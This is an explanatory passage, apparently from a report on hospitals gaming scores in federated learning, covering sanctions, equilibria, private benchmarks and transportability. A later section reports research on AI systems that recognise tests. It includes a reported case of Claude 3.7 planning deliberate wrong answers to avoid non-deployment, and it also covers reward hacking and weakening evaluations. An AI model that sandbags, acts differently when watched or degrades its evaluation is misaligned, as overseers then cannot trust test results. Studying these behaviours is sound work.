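The advantage shrinks as $s$ grows because the hospitals split one grant, and a hospital gains little from inflating its score when many others do the same. Gaming spreads until the advantage reaches zero, at a share of 40%. A sanction that reduces each gaming client's payoff by 0.05 on average changes the advantage to $0.05 - 0.25s$, and the share settles at 20%. If the welfare loss is 0.12 times the share, which matches the original loss of 0.036 at 30%, the sanction cuts the loss from 0.048 to 0.024. A test that fixes the share at 30% gives a loss of 0.036 both with and without the sanction, so the investigator concludes that the sanction has no effect.

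Real federations have no formula for the advantage, so the investigator has to estimate it. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of work on this problem, mostly on auctions, markets and games such as poker. In this method, the investigator starts with a short list of strategies, simulates different mixes of them, and averages each player's payoff over repeated runs. The goal is to find an equilibrium, a mix in which no player would gain by switching strategies.

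If ten hospitals are interchangeable and can either game or train honestly, only the number that game matters. A hypothetical set of simulations might give these average payoffs, in thousands of euros:

| Hospitals gaming | Each honest hospital | Each gaming hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | – |
| 1 | 51 | 56 |
| 2 | 50 | 54 |
| 3 | 49 | 52 |
| 4 | 48 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 47 |

The equilibrium has four gaming hospitals. When three game the metric, an honest hospital gets 49 and would get 50 by joining them. When four do, no hospital gains by switching, because a gaming one gets 50 and would get 49 by returning to honest training, while an honest one gets 48 and would get 47 by starting to game.

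Whether a hospital would gain by switching should be judged by comparing neighbouring rows, because a switch changes the mix of gaming and honest hospitals and therefore everyone's payoff. In the row for four, the gaming hospitals earn 2 more than the honest ones, but that gap alone doesn't show that another hospital would gain by joining them.

A sanction that lowers each gaming hospital's payoff by 2.5 on average moves the equilibrium to two gaming hospitals. The second hospital to game gets 51.5, compared with 51 for staying honest, but a third would get 49.5 instead of 50. If the sanction affects only payoffs and every hospital stays in the federation, the investigator can subtract the penalty from the gaming hospitals' existing payoffs, find the new equilibrium and look up the welfare for that row without training any new models. A new aggregation rule would require new training runs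 because it changes the model.

The investigator needs to record payoffs, which Kim and colleagues don't report for the image experiment. This means writing down how the coordinator turns scores into rewards and estimating the burden each behaviour places on a client. The burden may be the hardest part to determine, since a simulation can't show how much a hospital's staff resent preparing rare scans.

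### The cost of a reliable equilibrium

The number of mixes grows quickly with the number of strategies. With 30 interchangeable clients, there are 31 mixes of two strategies, 496 of three and 5,456 of four. At ten seeds per mix and ten minutes per run, these would take about two days, five weeks and just over a year, respectively. There are more mixes if the clients are not interchangeable. For example, with ten specialist clinics and 20 general hospitals, two strategies give 11 × 21 = 231 mixes.

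Checking one candidate equilibrium requires simulating fewer mixes than searching for all equilibria. For 30 interchangeable clients with three gaming scripts, testing whether honest training is an equilibrium takes only four mixes: one in which every client is honest, and one for each script in which a single client uses it. Comparing the honest mix with each of the others may still require many seeds, because one client has a small effect.

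Small payoff differences are a problem near any equilibrium where players are almost indifferent. Wellman and colleagues give an example with three bidders in a series of auctions. If all three bid half of what each item is worth to them, each earns 36.8 on average. If one switches to 30%, it earns 36.9. They simulated each mix of strategies 10,000 times, which is easy for an auction. Ten mixes with 10,000 runs each would take nearly two years in a sandbox where each run takes ten minutes.

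With too few runs, the investigator finds equilibria that don't exist. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 random auction games. At 100 runs per mix, many mixes wrongly passed as approximate equilibria, and the number fell steadily as the runs increased to 1,000. In the formula above, an error of 0.01 in the estimated advantage changes the estimated equilibrium share by 0.01/0.25, or four percentage points, so a report should give a range for the share.

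One way to judge the uncertainty is by *regret*, the most that any player could gain by switching strategies. If every estimated payoff is within 0.5 of its true value, no player in the estimated equilibrium can gain more than 1 by switching to another strategy on the list. Such guarantees can be too loose to be useful. In one small auction with 20 runs per mix, the guarantee allowed errors of 5.63 in each payoff. Wellman and colleagues instead drew new sets of results at random from the existing runs and recomputed the regret each time. Over 50 draws, it averaged 0.24, with a 95% level of 0.72, compared with a true regret of 0.01.

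These checks cover only the strategies on the list, and a hospital might have a better one that nobody simulated. The *double oracle* method searches for one by taking the current equilibrium, training a player to do as well as possible against it, and adding the result to the list. It repeats this until the search finds nothing better. The method gives the learning clients described earlier a fixed set of opponents to train against.

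Adding strategies can make the answer worse before it gets better. In a four-strategy game that Wellman and colleagues describe, the investigator adds the strategies one at a time. With only the first, a player in the resulting equilibrium could gain 3 by switching to a strategy not yet on the list. The possible gain rises to 4 with two strategies and 5 with three, then falls to zero when the fourth is added. An investigator who stops after three strategies could therefore have a worse answer than one who stops after the first.

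To choose between rules with the method, investigators solve the game again under each rule. In a 2006 study of a simulated supply-chain tournament, traders had been buying far too many parts at the start. The researchers raised the cost of storage and worked out a new equilibrium at each level. Higher costs reduced the buying, but no level they considered reasonable solved the problem. A coordinator might well find that sanctions also reduce metric gaming but don't solve it at any reasonable level.

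### When the starting point matters

The advantage from gaming can also grow as more clients do it. Suppose a coordinator can audit three of 30 clients per round and needs an audit to confirm that a client is gaming. It can see which clients look suspicious, and the gaming clients are the only ones that do. Gaming gains each client 0.10, and a caught client loses 0.20. If three clients game, the coordinator catches all of them. If nine do, each has a one-in-three chance of being caught, so the expected penalty is 0.067, which is less than the gain.

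The tipping point is six gaming clients, where the expected penalty is exactly 0.10. Gaming dies out below that number and spreads to everyone above it. A penalty slightly above 0.10 is enough to stop the first client, but once all 30 are gaming, each has only a one-in-ten chance of an audit, so the penalty has to exceed 1.0 before anyone wants to stop. Mild sanctions would therefore work in a simulation that starts with honest clients but fail in one that starts with gaming clients. Both results would be correct, so the investigator should try several starting shares of gaming clients and report every stable outcome.

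### How large a sanction needs to be

Kim and colleagues describe a client's payoff as $V - \alpha D$. Here $V$ is its reward net of ordinary costs, $D$ is its exposure to penalties (roughly, the number of violations the coordinator can expect to detect), and $\alpha$ is the sanction strength. If gaming raises the reward by $\Delta V$ and the exposure by $\Delta D$, it stops paying when

$$\alpha > \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta D}$$

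With an extra reward of 0.10 and an extra exposure of 0.20, the threshold is 0.5, which agrees with the earlier formula for the advantage. A sanction strength of 0.25 penalises a gaming client by 0.05 and reduces the share to 20%. A strength of 0.5 penalises it by 0.10 and reduces the share to zero.

The denominator is the extra exposure from gaming because audits sometimes flag honest clients too. If honest training has an exposure of 0.05 and gaming 0.25, only the difference of 0.20 affects the decision to game. But at $\alpha = 0.5$ every honest client also loses 0.025, so some may leave. An honest specialist such as the heart clinic may be as exposed as a hospital that drops its rare scans, and it can't lower that exposure by behaving differently.

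The threshold assumes that a client either games fully or not at all. A hospital could instead drop a fraction $z$ of its rare scans. Suppose this brings in $0.10z$ and adds an exposure of $0.20z^2$, because small omissions are hard to notice. Its net gain is

$$0.10\,z - 0.20\,\alpha z^2$$

which is largest at $z = 0.25/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, dropping everything gains the hospital nothing, but dropping half gains it 0.025. At $\alpha = 5$ it still drops 5% of its rare scans.

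Kim and colleagues state that under their assumptions a finite sanction always eliminates harmful gaming. This is true if clients choose from a finite list of behaviours, which they mention as the simplest case. The example here meets their conditions, but the claim fails because every sanction leaves some small amount of gaming worthwhile. A coordinator can accept this if the remaining harm is small. It is therefore useful to include partial gaming among the scripts, since a test of full gaming alone would put the threshold at 0.5.

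### Sanctions that also deter cooperation

Sanctions can discourage useful cooperation in the same way. Suppose several hospitals adopt a common guide for labelling rare diseases. The better labels raise each hospital's reward by 0.06, but the hospitals' updates become more alike, so a collusion audit flags them more often. If each hospital's exposure rises by 0.15, cooperating leaves it worse off when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.06/0.15, or 0.4.

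| Sanction strength | Net gain from gaming | Net gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.040 | +0.015 |
| 0.45 | +0.010 | −0.008 |
| 0.60 | −0.020 | −0.030 |

No sanction strength both stops gaming and preserves cooperation. The worst combination occurs at strengths between 0.4 and 0.5, where the useful coalition has broken up but participants still gain from gaming.

Kim and colleagues claim that the threshold for gaming is never higher than the one for cooperation, so a coordinator can always find a level between them. Their proof concedes that the range of suitable levels may be empty and then concludes that the thresholds are in the right order anyway. In an appendix they add the condition that the audits penalise cooperation no more heavily than gaming. The example satisfies this condition, since 0.15 is less than 0.20, and the order is still wrong. What matters is the reward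 per unit of exposure:

$$\frac{\Delta V_{\text{coop}}}{\Delta D_{\text{coop}}} \ge \frac{\Delta V_{\text{game}}}{\Delta D_{\text{game}}}$$

If this fails, changing the size of the penalty won't help, and the coordinator has to improve the audits or the rewards. Hospitals could register their shared labelling guide in advance, so auditors know why the updates look alike. If this cuts the extra exposure from 0.15 to 0.10, the cooperation threshold rises to 0.6, and any sanction strength between 0.5 and 0.6 works. Alternatively, a better test for missing rare cases could raise the exposure of gaming from 0.20 to 0.30, which lowers the gaming threshold to 0.33.

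Another difficulty with the cooperation threshold is that Kim and colleagues' formal condition leaves out the benefit of the other members' cooperation. It compares each member's payoff from its part of the joint plan with its payoff from honest training, assuming in both cases that everyone else stays honest. A hospital that shares its scans when nobody else does gets nothing in return, so data pooling would fail the test even if every member gained from it. An investigator should compute the payoffs with the whole coalition cooperating, and then check separately whether any member would do better by leaving.

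### Private tests in a simulated benchmarking market

Changing the test is an alternative to punishing those who game it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in the market for AI models, where companies compete on public benchmarks. The simulation involves no federated training, but its participants respond to the scores, unlike Kim and colleagues' scripted gamers.

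The simulation has six companies that build models, an evaluator that publishes scores, a regulator, four types of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of consumers. Each model has a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety, and each benchmark is a weighted average of these abilities. The companies can't see the weights, but they estimate them from their models' scores. They divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Consumers look at the scores when choosing a model, but their satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities and their own needs. A run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month, and ends with 13 benchmarks in use.

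Dave and colleagues compared five arrangements, from fully public benchmarks to fully private ones. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between the published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark matches best. Language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders in one version, with ten runs per arrangement, and simple rules made them in the other, with 50 runs.

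In the language-model version, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. In the rule-based version, the same move narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on those three plus Adversarial Robustness, where the change was small in both versions.

The gap between test scores and consumer satisfaction can widen because private tests weight abilities slightly differently from public ones. Clinical Reasoning mostly measures medical knowledge, but the companies have invested more in reasoning. As a simplified example, suppose a model has only two abilities, with 0.50 in knowledge and 0.70 in reasoning. It scores 0.57 on a public test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35. It scores 0.63 on a private test that reverses those weights, though the model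 hasn't changed. If consumer satisfaction is 0.55, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.08.

The same thing could happen to the hospitals. A coordinator might build a private test from whatever rare scans are available, and these could come mostly from diseases the model already recognises well. The test would be hard to game, but it would overstate how well the model does on rare diseases in general. Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the private part of the score tracks welfare.

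Dave and colleagues checked whether the different weights caused the widening by making the benchmarks private but keeping the public weights. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40–70% of runs, roughly as expected by chance. With the altered weights, the three benchmarks' gaps had widened in all ten language-model runs and in at least 96% of the rule-based ones. They also checked the result in smaller experiments with two other language models, using three runs each.

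The two versions agree on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, which shows that the result doesn't depend on how a language model reasons. But both versions use the same scoring formula, so their agreement can't show that the formula is realistic. Dave and colleagues themselves chose the benchmark weights and most of what determines satisfaction. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict real markets.

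Changes in what the companies invested in after the tests became private also had almost no measurable effect on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues took the models' abilities at the end of the runs and scored them with both sets of weights. This alone reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 and, in the rule-based version, 93–96% of its size. Scoring the starting abilities instead gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks, so the companies' behaviour over the whole run did matter.

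This suggests a quick preliminary check for a federation. The coordinator can score its existing models with both the current test and the proposed private one, then compare the results with performance on as wide a sample of patients as possible. If the private test overstates performance even before anyone has adapted to it, there is little point in simulating how the hospitals would respond. The comparison should cover several groups of patients, since the choice of group can reverse the result. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched from narrowing to widening or the reverse.

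## How far simulated gaming carries over to deployed federated systems

Suppose gaming lowers accuracy on rare diagnoses by 4% in a testbed, and a private test halves the loss. A coordinator could conclude that gaming will also lower this accuracy in the real federation, that the private test will work better there than the current rules, and that the loss will be about 4% under the current rules and 2% with the private test. These conclusions concern the direction of an effect, the ranking of rules and the size of a loss, and they need different amounts of evidence.

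A simulated ranking of the rules can be right even if the sizes of the losses are wrong. If the real losses are half the simulated ones under both rules, the private test is still better, with a loss of 1% compared with 2% under the current rules. If the testbed overstates both losses by five percentage points, the real losses are −1% under the current rules and −3% under the private test, so gaming helps patients slightly under both, and the private test is still better. An error that differs between the rules is more dangerous because it can reverse the ranking. If the private test makes three real hospitals leave, and the testbed didn't allow hospitals to leave, the real loss could be 4% under the current rules and 7% under the private test.

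### What the existing results suggest

Kim and colleagues don't compare any simulated Price of Gaming with one from a deployed federation, but their two testbeds allow a rough check of whether results carry over from one set-up to another. Gaming lowered welfare in both, by 66% in the simulator but only 4% in the Fashion-MNIST sandbox, and the metric didn't move in the same direction in the two testbeds. Results carried over better among the three Fashion-MNIST experiments with a head-only score, where the Price of Gaming ranged from 4% to about 6%.

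Kim and colleagues describe the Fashion-MNIST federation as a real-world experiment, but all its clients ran on a single machine. In their discussion of limitations, they say they don't claim to cover large production systems, and that readers should take their thresholds and comparisons as qualitative descriptions of stylised populations. This more cautious account fits the evidence better than the claim in their abstract that the experiments match the quantitative patterns their framework predicts.

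There is also a theoretical reason to expect the direction to carry over. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees whose boss can measure only some of their work. They apply it to AI agents, but it fits a hospital just as well. The hospital divides a fixed amount of effort between common and rare diagnoses. The designer gives each a weight $w$, and the score rewards only common ones, with weight $r$. If $\lambda$ is how far the reward drives the hospital's behaviour, the hospital acts as if the weights were

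$$\tilde{w}_{\text{common}} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)w, \qquad \tilde{w}_{\text{rare}} = (1-\lambda)w$$

Whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, rare diagnoses get relatively less weight than the designer wants, and so less effort. The size of the loss is much less certain. If $w = r = 1$ and the quality of each kind of diagnosis grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is 50–50. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the hospital spends 80% of its effort on common diagnoses, and total quality falls by about 5%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it spends 55%, and total quality falls by about 0.1%.

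The model assumes that the hospital responds to the reward, so it is not evidence that real hospitals do. Wang and Huang also point out that the distortion shrinks if work on measured tasks improves the unmeasured ones. This may happen when training on common scans helps the trained model read scans in general. A prediction about direction holds only for a stated definition of welfare, since the same gaming that lowered tail accuracy in the sandbox raised overall accuracy.

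### How often clients game and what gaming does

The expected loss in a deployed federation depends on how many clients game the metric as well as on the harm they do. If $p(s)$ is the probability that $s$ hospitals game and $L(s)$ is the resulting welfare loss, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_s p(s)\,L(s)$$

A scripted testbed estimates only $L(s)$, because the investigator chooses $s$. The hypothetical figures below apply the same testbed losses to two federations of ten hospitals, one with strict contracts and one that pays large bonuses for a high score.

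| Hospitals gaming | Welfare loss in testbed | Probability with strict contracts | Probability with large bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.30 |

The expected loss is about 0.006 with strict contracts and 0.040 with large bonuses, roughly seven times as much. An investigator who ran only the scenario with three gaming hospitals would report 0.036 for both.

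Research on poisoning has already had an argument about assumed shares. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that leading attacks assumed an adversary who controls up to 25% of clients, and leading defences up to 50%. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own with far smaller shares, on image and purchase data. In data poisoning, the compromised clients train on mislabelled examples, and in model poisoning, the attacker alters their updates directly. When the server simply averaged the updates, the model's accuracy was:

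| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems overstated for model poisoning, where compromising one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points. Their case is stronger for servers with a defence, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings even with 1% of clients compromised.

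These small shares of compromised participants don't carry over to metric gaming. A poisoner has to break into other people's phones or servers, which is expensive at scale, while a hospital that games the metric already controls its own training. If the rewards are large enough, every hospital might game the metric.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in federations of organisations, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software. The contracts may deter gaming too, but well-maintained software won't, since a hospital that deliberately leaves out its rare scans is using the software as intended. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in such federations, even with plain averaging. However, the attacks they studied aim to lower overall accuracy, and a test of overall accuracy would have missed the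 harm from gaming in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

### When an effect can be transported

The expected-loss formula assumes three real hospitals that game the metric do as much damage as three scripted ones. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a general method for checking such assumptions. They call a causal effect *transportable* if researchers can compute it for a new population using experiments in the original population and observational data from both.

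In one of their examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the results by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, $do(x)$ means the researchers assigned the treatment $x$, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment works for 10% of younger people and 30% of older ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, it works for 16% of them overall. If half of New Yorkers are younger, it works for 20% of them.

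The expected-loss formula has the same form, with the number of gaming hospitals in place of age. But another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples shows why that number may be a poor variable. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, a New Yorker with a given skill level is probably younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level. The treatment may then affect them differently, because their response depends on age.

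The damage to the hospitals' model likewise depends on the missing scans, and the number of gaming hospitals only roughly indicates how many are missing. Suppose three of the ten hospitals hold 200 rare scans each, and the other seven share 400. Kim and colleagues chose their gaming clients at random, and three hospitals chosen that way would hold 300 rare scans on average. In a real federation, the three with the most rare scans may have the strongest reason to game, because those scans pull down their scores. If they leave out all their rare scans, 600 are missing. An investigator can largely avoid this problem by recording the loss for each share of rare scans withheld.

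Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss a case much like metric gaming. Doctors may judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol, because measuring its effect on heart disease takes much longer. Once cholesterol becomes the accepted measure, drug companies look for ways to lower it directly, and cholesterol levels in the population change. Pearl and Bareinboim show how to reweight the earlier results for the new levels, as long as the drug's effect on heart disease at each cholesterol level hasn't changed.

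Under metric gaming, a given score may no longer indicate the same welfare. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the score was higher under gaming than in the honest run, but tail accuracy was lower. An investigator therefore can't use the relationship between score and welfare in honest runs to estimate welfare in a federation where some clients game the metric.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such conditions by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both. In a federation, the rules affect how many scans the hospitals withhold, the withheld scans affect the model, and the model affects patients. If only the hospitals' response to the rules differs, the investigator can keep the testbed's losses and change the probabilities. If the real server also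 combines updates differently, the investigator has to rerun the testbed with the real server's method. If every mechanism differs, nothing carries over. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether the similarities are enough for results to carry over.

Pearl and Bareinboim analyze only differences that arise naturally, not those that come from how researchers design a study. Many differences between a testbed and a real federation come from study design, so their theorems don't settle whether a simulated result carries over. But they also observe that researchers readily list threats to a result and rarely state the assumptions under which it would hold. A report on simulated gaming could state that the loss should carry over if the hospitals use the same model and averaging rule, hold similar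 data, and withhold the same share of rare scans. The hospitals' staff could then point out which of these assumptions are false.

### Differences in clients and data

In the Fashion-MNIST federation, all clients hold about the same number of images, but in a real federation three large hospitals might hold 60% of all scans. A testbed with equal clients and the same share of clients gaming the metric understates the loss if those three hospitals are the ones gaming it, and overstates the loss if three small clinics are. The total number of clients also matters, since one gaming hospital has a third of the weight in a federation of three equal hospitals but a thirtieth in a federation of thirty.

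When the server samples only some of the clients for each round, the results mostly become more variable. If nine of 30 clients game the metric and the server picks ten at random, an average of three of the ten game it, but in about one round in ten, at least five do. If the coordinator releases the model from the round with the highest public score, which is likely to be a round with many gaming clients, a testbed that averages the last ten rounds can understate the harm.

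The distribution of rare cases probably has a larger effect. Every Fashion-MNIST client holds images from every tail class, so the 21 honest clients still supply the kinds of images that the nine gaming clients discard. If only one real hospital treats a certain disease and leaves out those scans, the model can't learn about the disease from any other client. A testbed with evenly spread data therefore tends to understate the worst-case loss. Kim and colleagues' later experiments divided the data more unevenly and found greater harm from gaming, as expected, but other details of the experiments may also have differed.

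### Differences in rewards and knowledge

Scripted clients don't respond to rewards, but in a real federation the incentive to game a score depends on how the coordinator divides the money. In the earlier example, gaming brought a hospital an extra €10,000 and cost it €2,000 in staff time. If all ten hospitals split the €10,000 equally, that hospital gets €1,000 and loses €1,000 overall. A hospital may also use the finished model on its own patients with rare diseases, which gives it a reason to train properly. Where rewards depend only weakly on the score, a testbed with a fixed gaming share will overstate the expected loss.

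Scripted clients also have the exact list of classes that the score covers, and may have access to the test images. A real hospital might see only its own total score and guess wrongly which diseases count. In that case, the testbed overstates how much gaming raises the metric, and probably the harm as well. But hospital staff may know things that the investigator doesn't. For example, they might recognise that all the test scans come from one make of scanner and train mainly on scans from that make. A testbed that doesn't script this strategy would understate the harm.

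### Defences and secure aggregation

A real server may have defences that the testbed lacks. One of the simplest is *norm-bounding*, which shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 0.9 stays the same. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm-bounding, which takes little computation, protects against the best poisoning attacks about as well as far more elaborate defences.

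Norm-bounding, which limits the length of each update, probably does little against a hospital that just leaves out some of its scans, because the resulting update can be of ordinary length. Kim and colleagues limited updates in the same way in their privacy experiment, and gaming still reduced welfare by 6.1% in the run without noise. This is only weak evidence, because they don't report how many updates the limit shortened. But it gives no reason to expect norm-bounding to make the real loss much smaller than the simulated one.

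Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting the size of each client's dataset is highly effective against data poisoning. A similar limit on claimed dataset sizes would help against some gaming. In the earlier pooling example, a limit of 3,000 scans would cut the three hospitals' share of the weight from 56% back to 30%. A testbed without this limit would therefore overstate the harm from exaggerated claims in a deployed system that has it, but not the harm from dropped scans.

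Stricter defences can themselves reduce welfare. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared methods for combining updates on CIFAR10, using 1,000 clients with different kinds of data. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. Taking the median of each parameter reached 84.2%, and Krum, which selects a single client's update, reached only 46.9%. Krum would rarely select an honest specialist's update. If the real server uses such a method and the testbed uses plain averaging, the testbed is likely to overstate honest welfare. Its estimate of the loss from gaming could be too high or too low, because the server's defence may exclude gaming clients or the honest specialists whose data the model needs.

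Secure aggregation doesn't change the harm done by a given set of updates, because their average stays the same, but it can change how many clients game the metric. A hospital can hide a strange update more easily, but the coordinator finds it harder to reward that hospital for its individual contribution. A testbed that leaves out secure aggregation could therefore overestimate or underestimate gaming. Its ranking of rules is even less likely to carry over, because a rule that screens individual updates may win in the testbed and be impossible to apply in the real federation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully model secure aggregation or other cryptographic limits on what audits can reveal.

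### Adaptation and exit

Real hospitals can learn from experience and from each other. One might start by dropping a few scans, notice that its ranking improves, and drop more. If others copy it, a testbed with fixed scripts will understate the loss. But the coordinator also learns, and might add rare diseases to the score after doctors complain. A 40-round test with constant behaviour and constant rules can't show whether the hospitals or the coordinator would adapt faster. Kim and colleagues say their behavioural model leaves out adaptive strategies, differences in clients' attitudes to risk, coalitions, and participants who pose as several clients.

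Clients can also leave a real federation, but not the one in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. Suppose three of ten hospitals game the metric, and three honest hospitals leave because they keep losing money to the gaming ones. The gaming share rises from 30% to 43%, although no other hospital has started to game. The experiment would then understate the loss from gaming, but it would overstate the loss if heavy penalties drove away the gaming hospitals instead.

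Clients can leave the simulator easily, and their departure accounts for much of its 66% loss. Hospitals with multi-year contracts may be unable to leave, or may need the model enough to put up with some unfairness, so the simulated loss is probably too high for such a federation. Exit is also a likely reason for a ranking of rules not to hold in deployment, because a rule may reduce gaming among the hospitals that stay while causing more hospitals to leave.

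### Participants who recognise a test

Unlike scripted clients, real organisations may behave differently when they are being watched, so a coordinator who runs a pilot with real hospitals may misjudge how many of them game the metric. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for AI systems, but several of its examples involve companies. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode during them. Some smartphones increase their performance when they run common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them several months later, after a firmware update.

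Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much the value of testing depends on whether an AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A company thinks it equally likely that its AI coding assistant is safe or that it deliberately writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. If an unsafe assistant would behave the same way in both settings, passing 1,000 tests lowers the odds that the assistant is unsafe from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If an unsafe assistant would instead recognise every test and behave well, the odds remain even.

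The same reasoning applies to a 40-round pilot with hospitals. Suppose the coordinator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hospital would drop its rare scans in one round out of ten, and that an audit would always reveal this. If the hospital doesn't know it is in a pilot, 40 clean rounds lower the probability to about 1.5%. If the hospital recognises 90% of the pilot rounds and behaves well in those, it drops scans in only 1% of all pilot rounds, and 40 clean rounds lower the probability only to about 40%.

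A pilot can make gaming look rarer than it is in deployment, even if nobody sets out to deceive the coordinator, because a hospital has little reason to game a score that brings no money. It could also make gaming look more common if staff feel free to try tricks that they would never risk with real patients.

Participants that learn can come to behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured replication rates in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the tests and quickly everywhere else. A learning client in a testbed could likewise end up training honestly only in audited rounds if the timing of the audits is predictable.

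Language models may recognise a test from its content. In one case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 took a biology test with documentation saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics and answered correctly. A language model playing a hospital in a testbed might similarly avoid gaming the metric because it takes the scenario for an ethics test, and the investigator would then underestimate how many clients game the metric in deployment.

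*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a participant must also forget whether it has already been through a simulation. Otherwise it could work out that the test is over and deployment has begun. An investigator can restart a language model without memory of earlier runs, but can't make a hospital's staff forget a pilot. With real hospitals, it is better to place unannounced tests in ordinary training rounds, so that there is no separate test period to recognise.

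### Participants who weaken the evaluation

So far, the coordinator's tests have measured what they were built to measure, even if clients exploited what the tests left out. Wang and Huang suggest that a sufficiently capable participant may also make the evaluation less informative. They call ordinary gaming within a fixed evaluation the *Goodhart regime*, and the weakening of the evaluation the *Campbell regime*, in which a participant produces work that is harder to assess. For example, a hospital could process its scans in so many complicated steps that an auditor can no longer tell which scans it used.

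In their model, a participant with total resources $B$ spends an amount $m$ on weakening the evaluation and the rest on its work. The evaluation originally covers $K_0$ aspects of quality, and its coverage falls to

$$K(m) = K_0 - h(m)$$

where $h(m)$ is the coverage lost. A participant with few resources does best by spending all of them on its work, because the first improvements in quality are very valuable. As its resources grow, further improvements in the work bring in less and less, and weakening the evaluation may eventually pay better. Wang and Huang conjecture that this happens above some threshold of capability. They also conjecture that welfare may fall just above the threshold, so that a more capable participant produces a worse result.

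Both claims are unproven. Wang and Huang assume that evaluation covers less as participants become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. Their partial argument shows that at some level of resources, weakening the evaluation becomes as profitable as doing more work. It doesn't show that this happens only once, so a participant might start weakening the evaluation as its resources grow and later stop. They say that a test would require sufficiently capable systems. Their argument is also about AI agents, not hospitals.

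Hospitals may have a simpler way to weaken an evaluation, because the coordinator often depends on them for test scans. Suppose half of all rare scans are easy to read and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, so its true accuracy is 70%. If a hospital that supplies half of the test scans sends only easy ones, three quarters of the test is easy, and the measured accuracy is 80%. If gaming then lowers the model's accuracy on both kinds by five points, the measured accuracy is 75%, which looks to the coordinator like an improvement on the original 70%, although true accuracy has fallen to 65%.

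A testbed with an untouched test set would still measure the five-point loss correctly, but it would not show that the real coordinator can't see the loss and so might leave the rules unchanged for years. It would also favour rules that rely heavily on private tests, even if the hospitals supply the scans for those tests. An investigator can check for this by adding a script in which some clients supply unusually easy test scans and keeping a separate test set that no client can influence.

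## Checking a simulated estimate against logs and audits

A working federation keeps records such as the public score after each round, the hospitals that took part, audit results and often a saved copy of each model. The coordinator can compare these with the testbed's predictions. Kim and colleagues suggest looking at past episodes of suspected gaming and at changes in the rules. They also test how well an audit of only some clients recovers the welfare loss. The records contain no all-honest run, so the coordinator always has to estimate how the model would have done without gaming.

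### Past episodes of gaming

In a hypothetical case, an investigation finds that three hospitals left out their rare scans from March to May. Accuracy on rare diagnoses fell from 0.60 in the months before to 0.57 during the episode, while the public score rose from 0.90 to 0.92. The apparent Price of Gaming is (0.60 − 0.57)/0.60, or 5%.

Kim and colleagues treat such a figure as a lower bound, presumably because the worst episode the rules allow is unlikely to be the one on record. But the bound holds only if the coordinator is right about what accuracy would have been in the spring without gaming:

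| Spring accuracy without gaming | True loss | Loss according to the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62, because the model was still improving | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.60, as in the months before | 0.03 | 0.03 |
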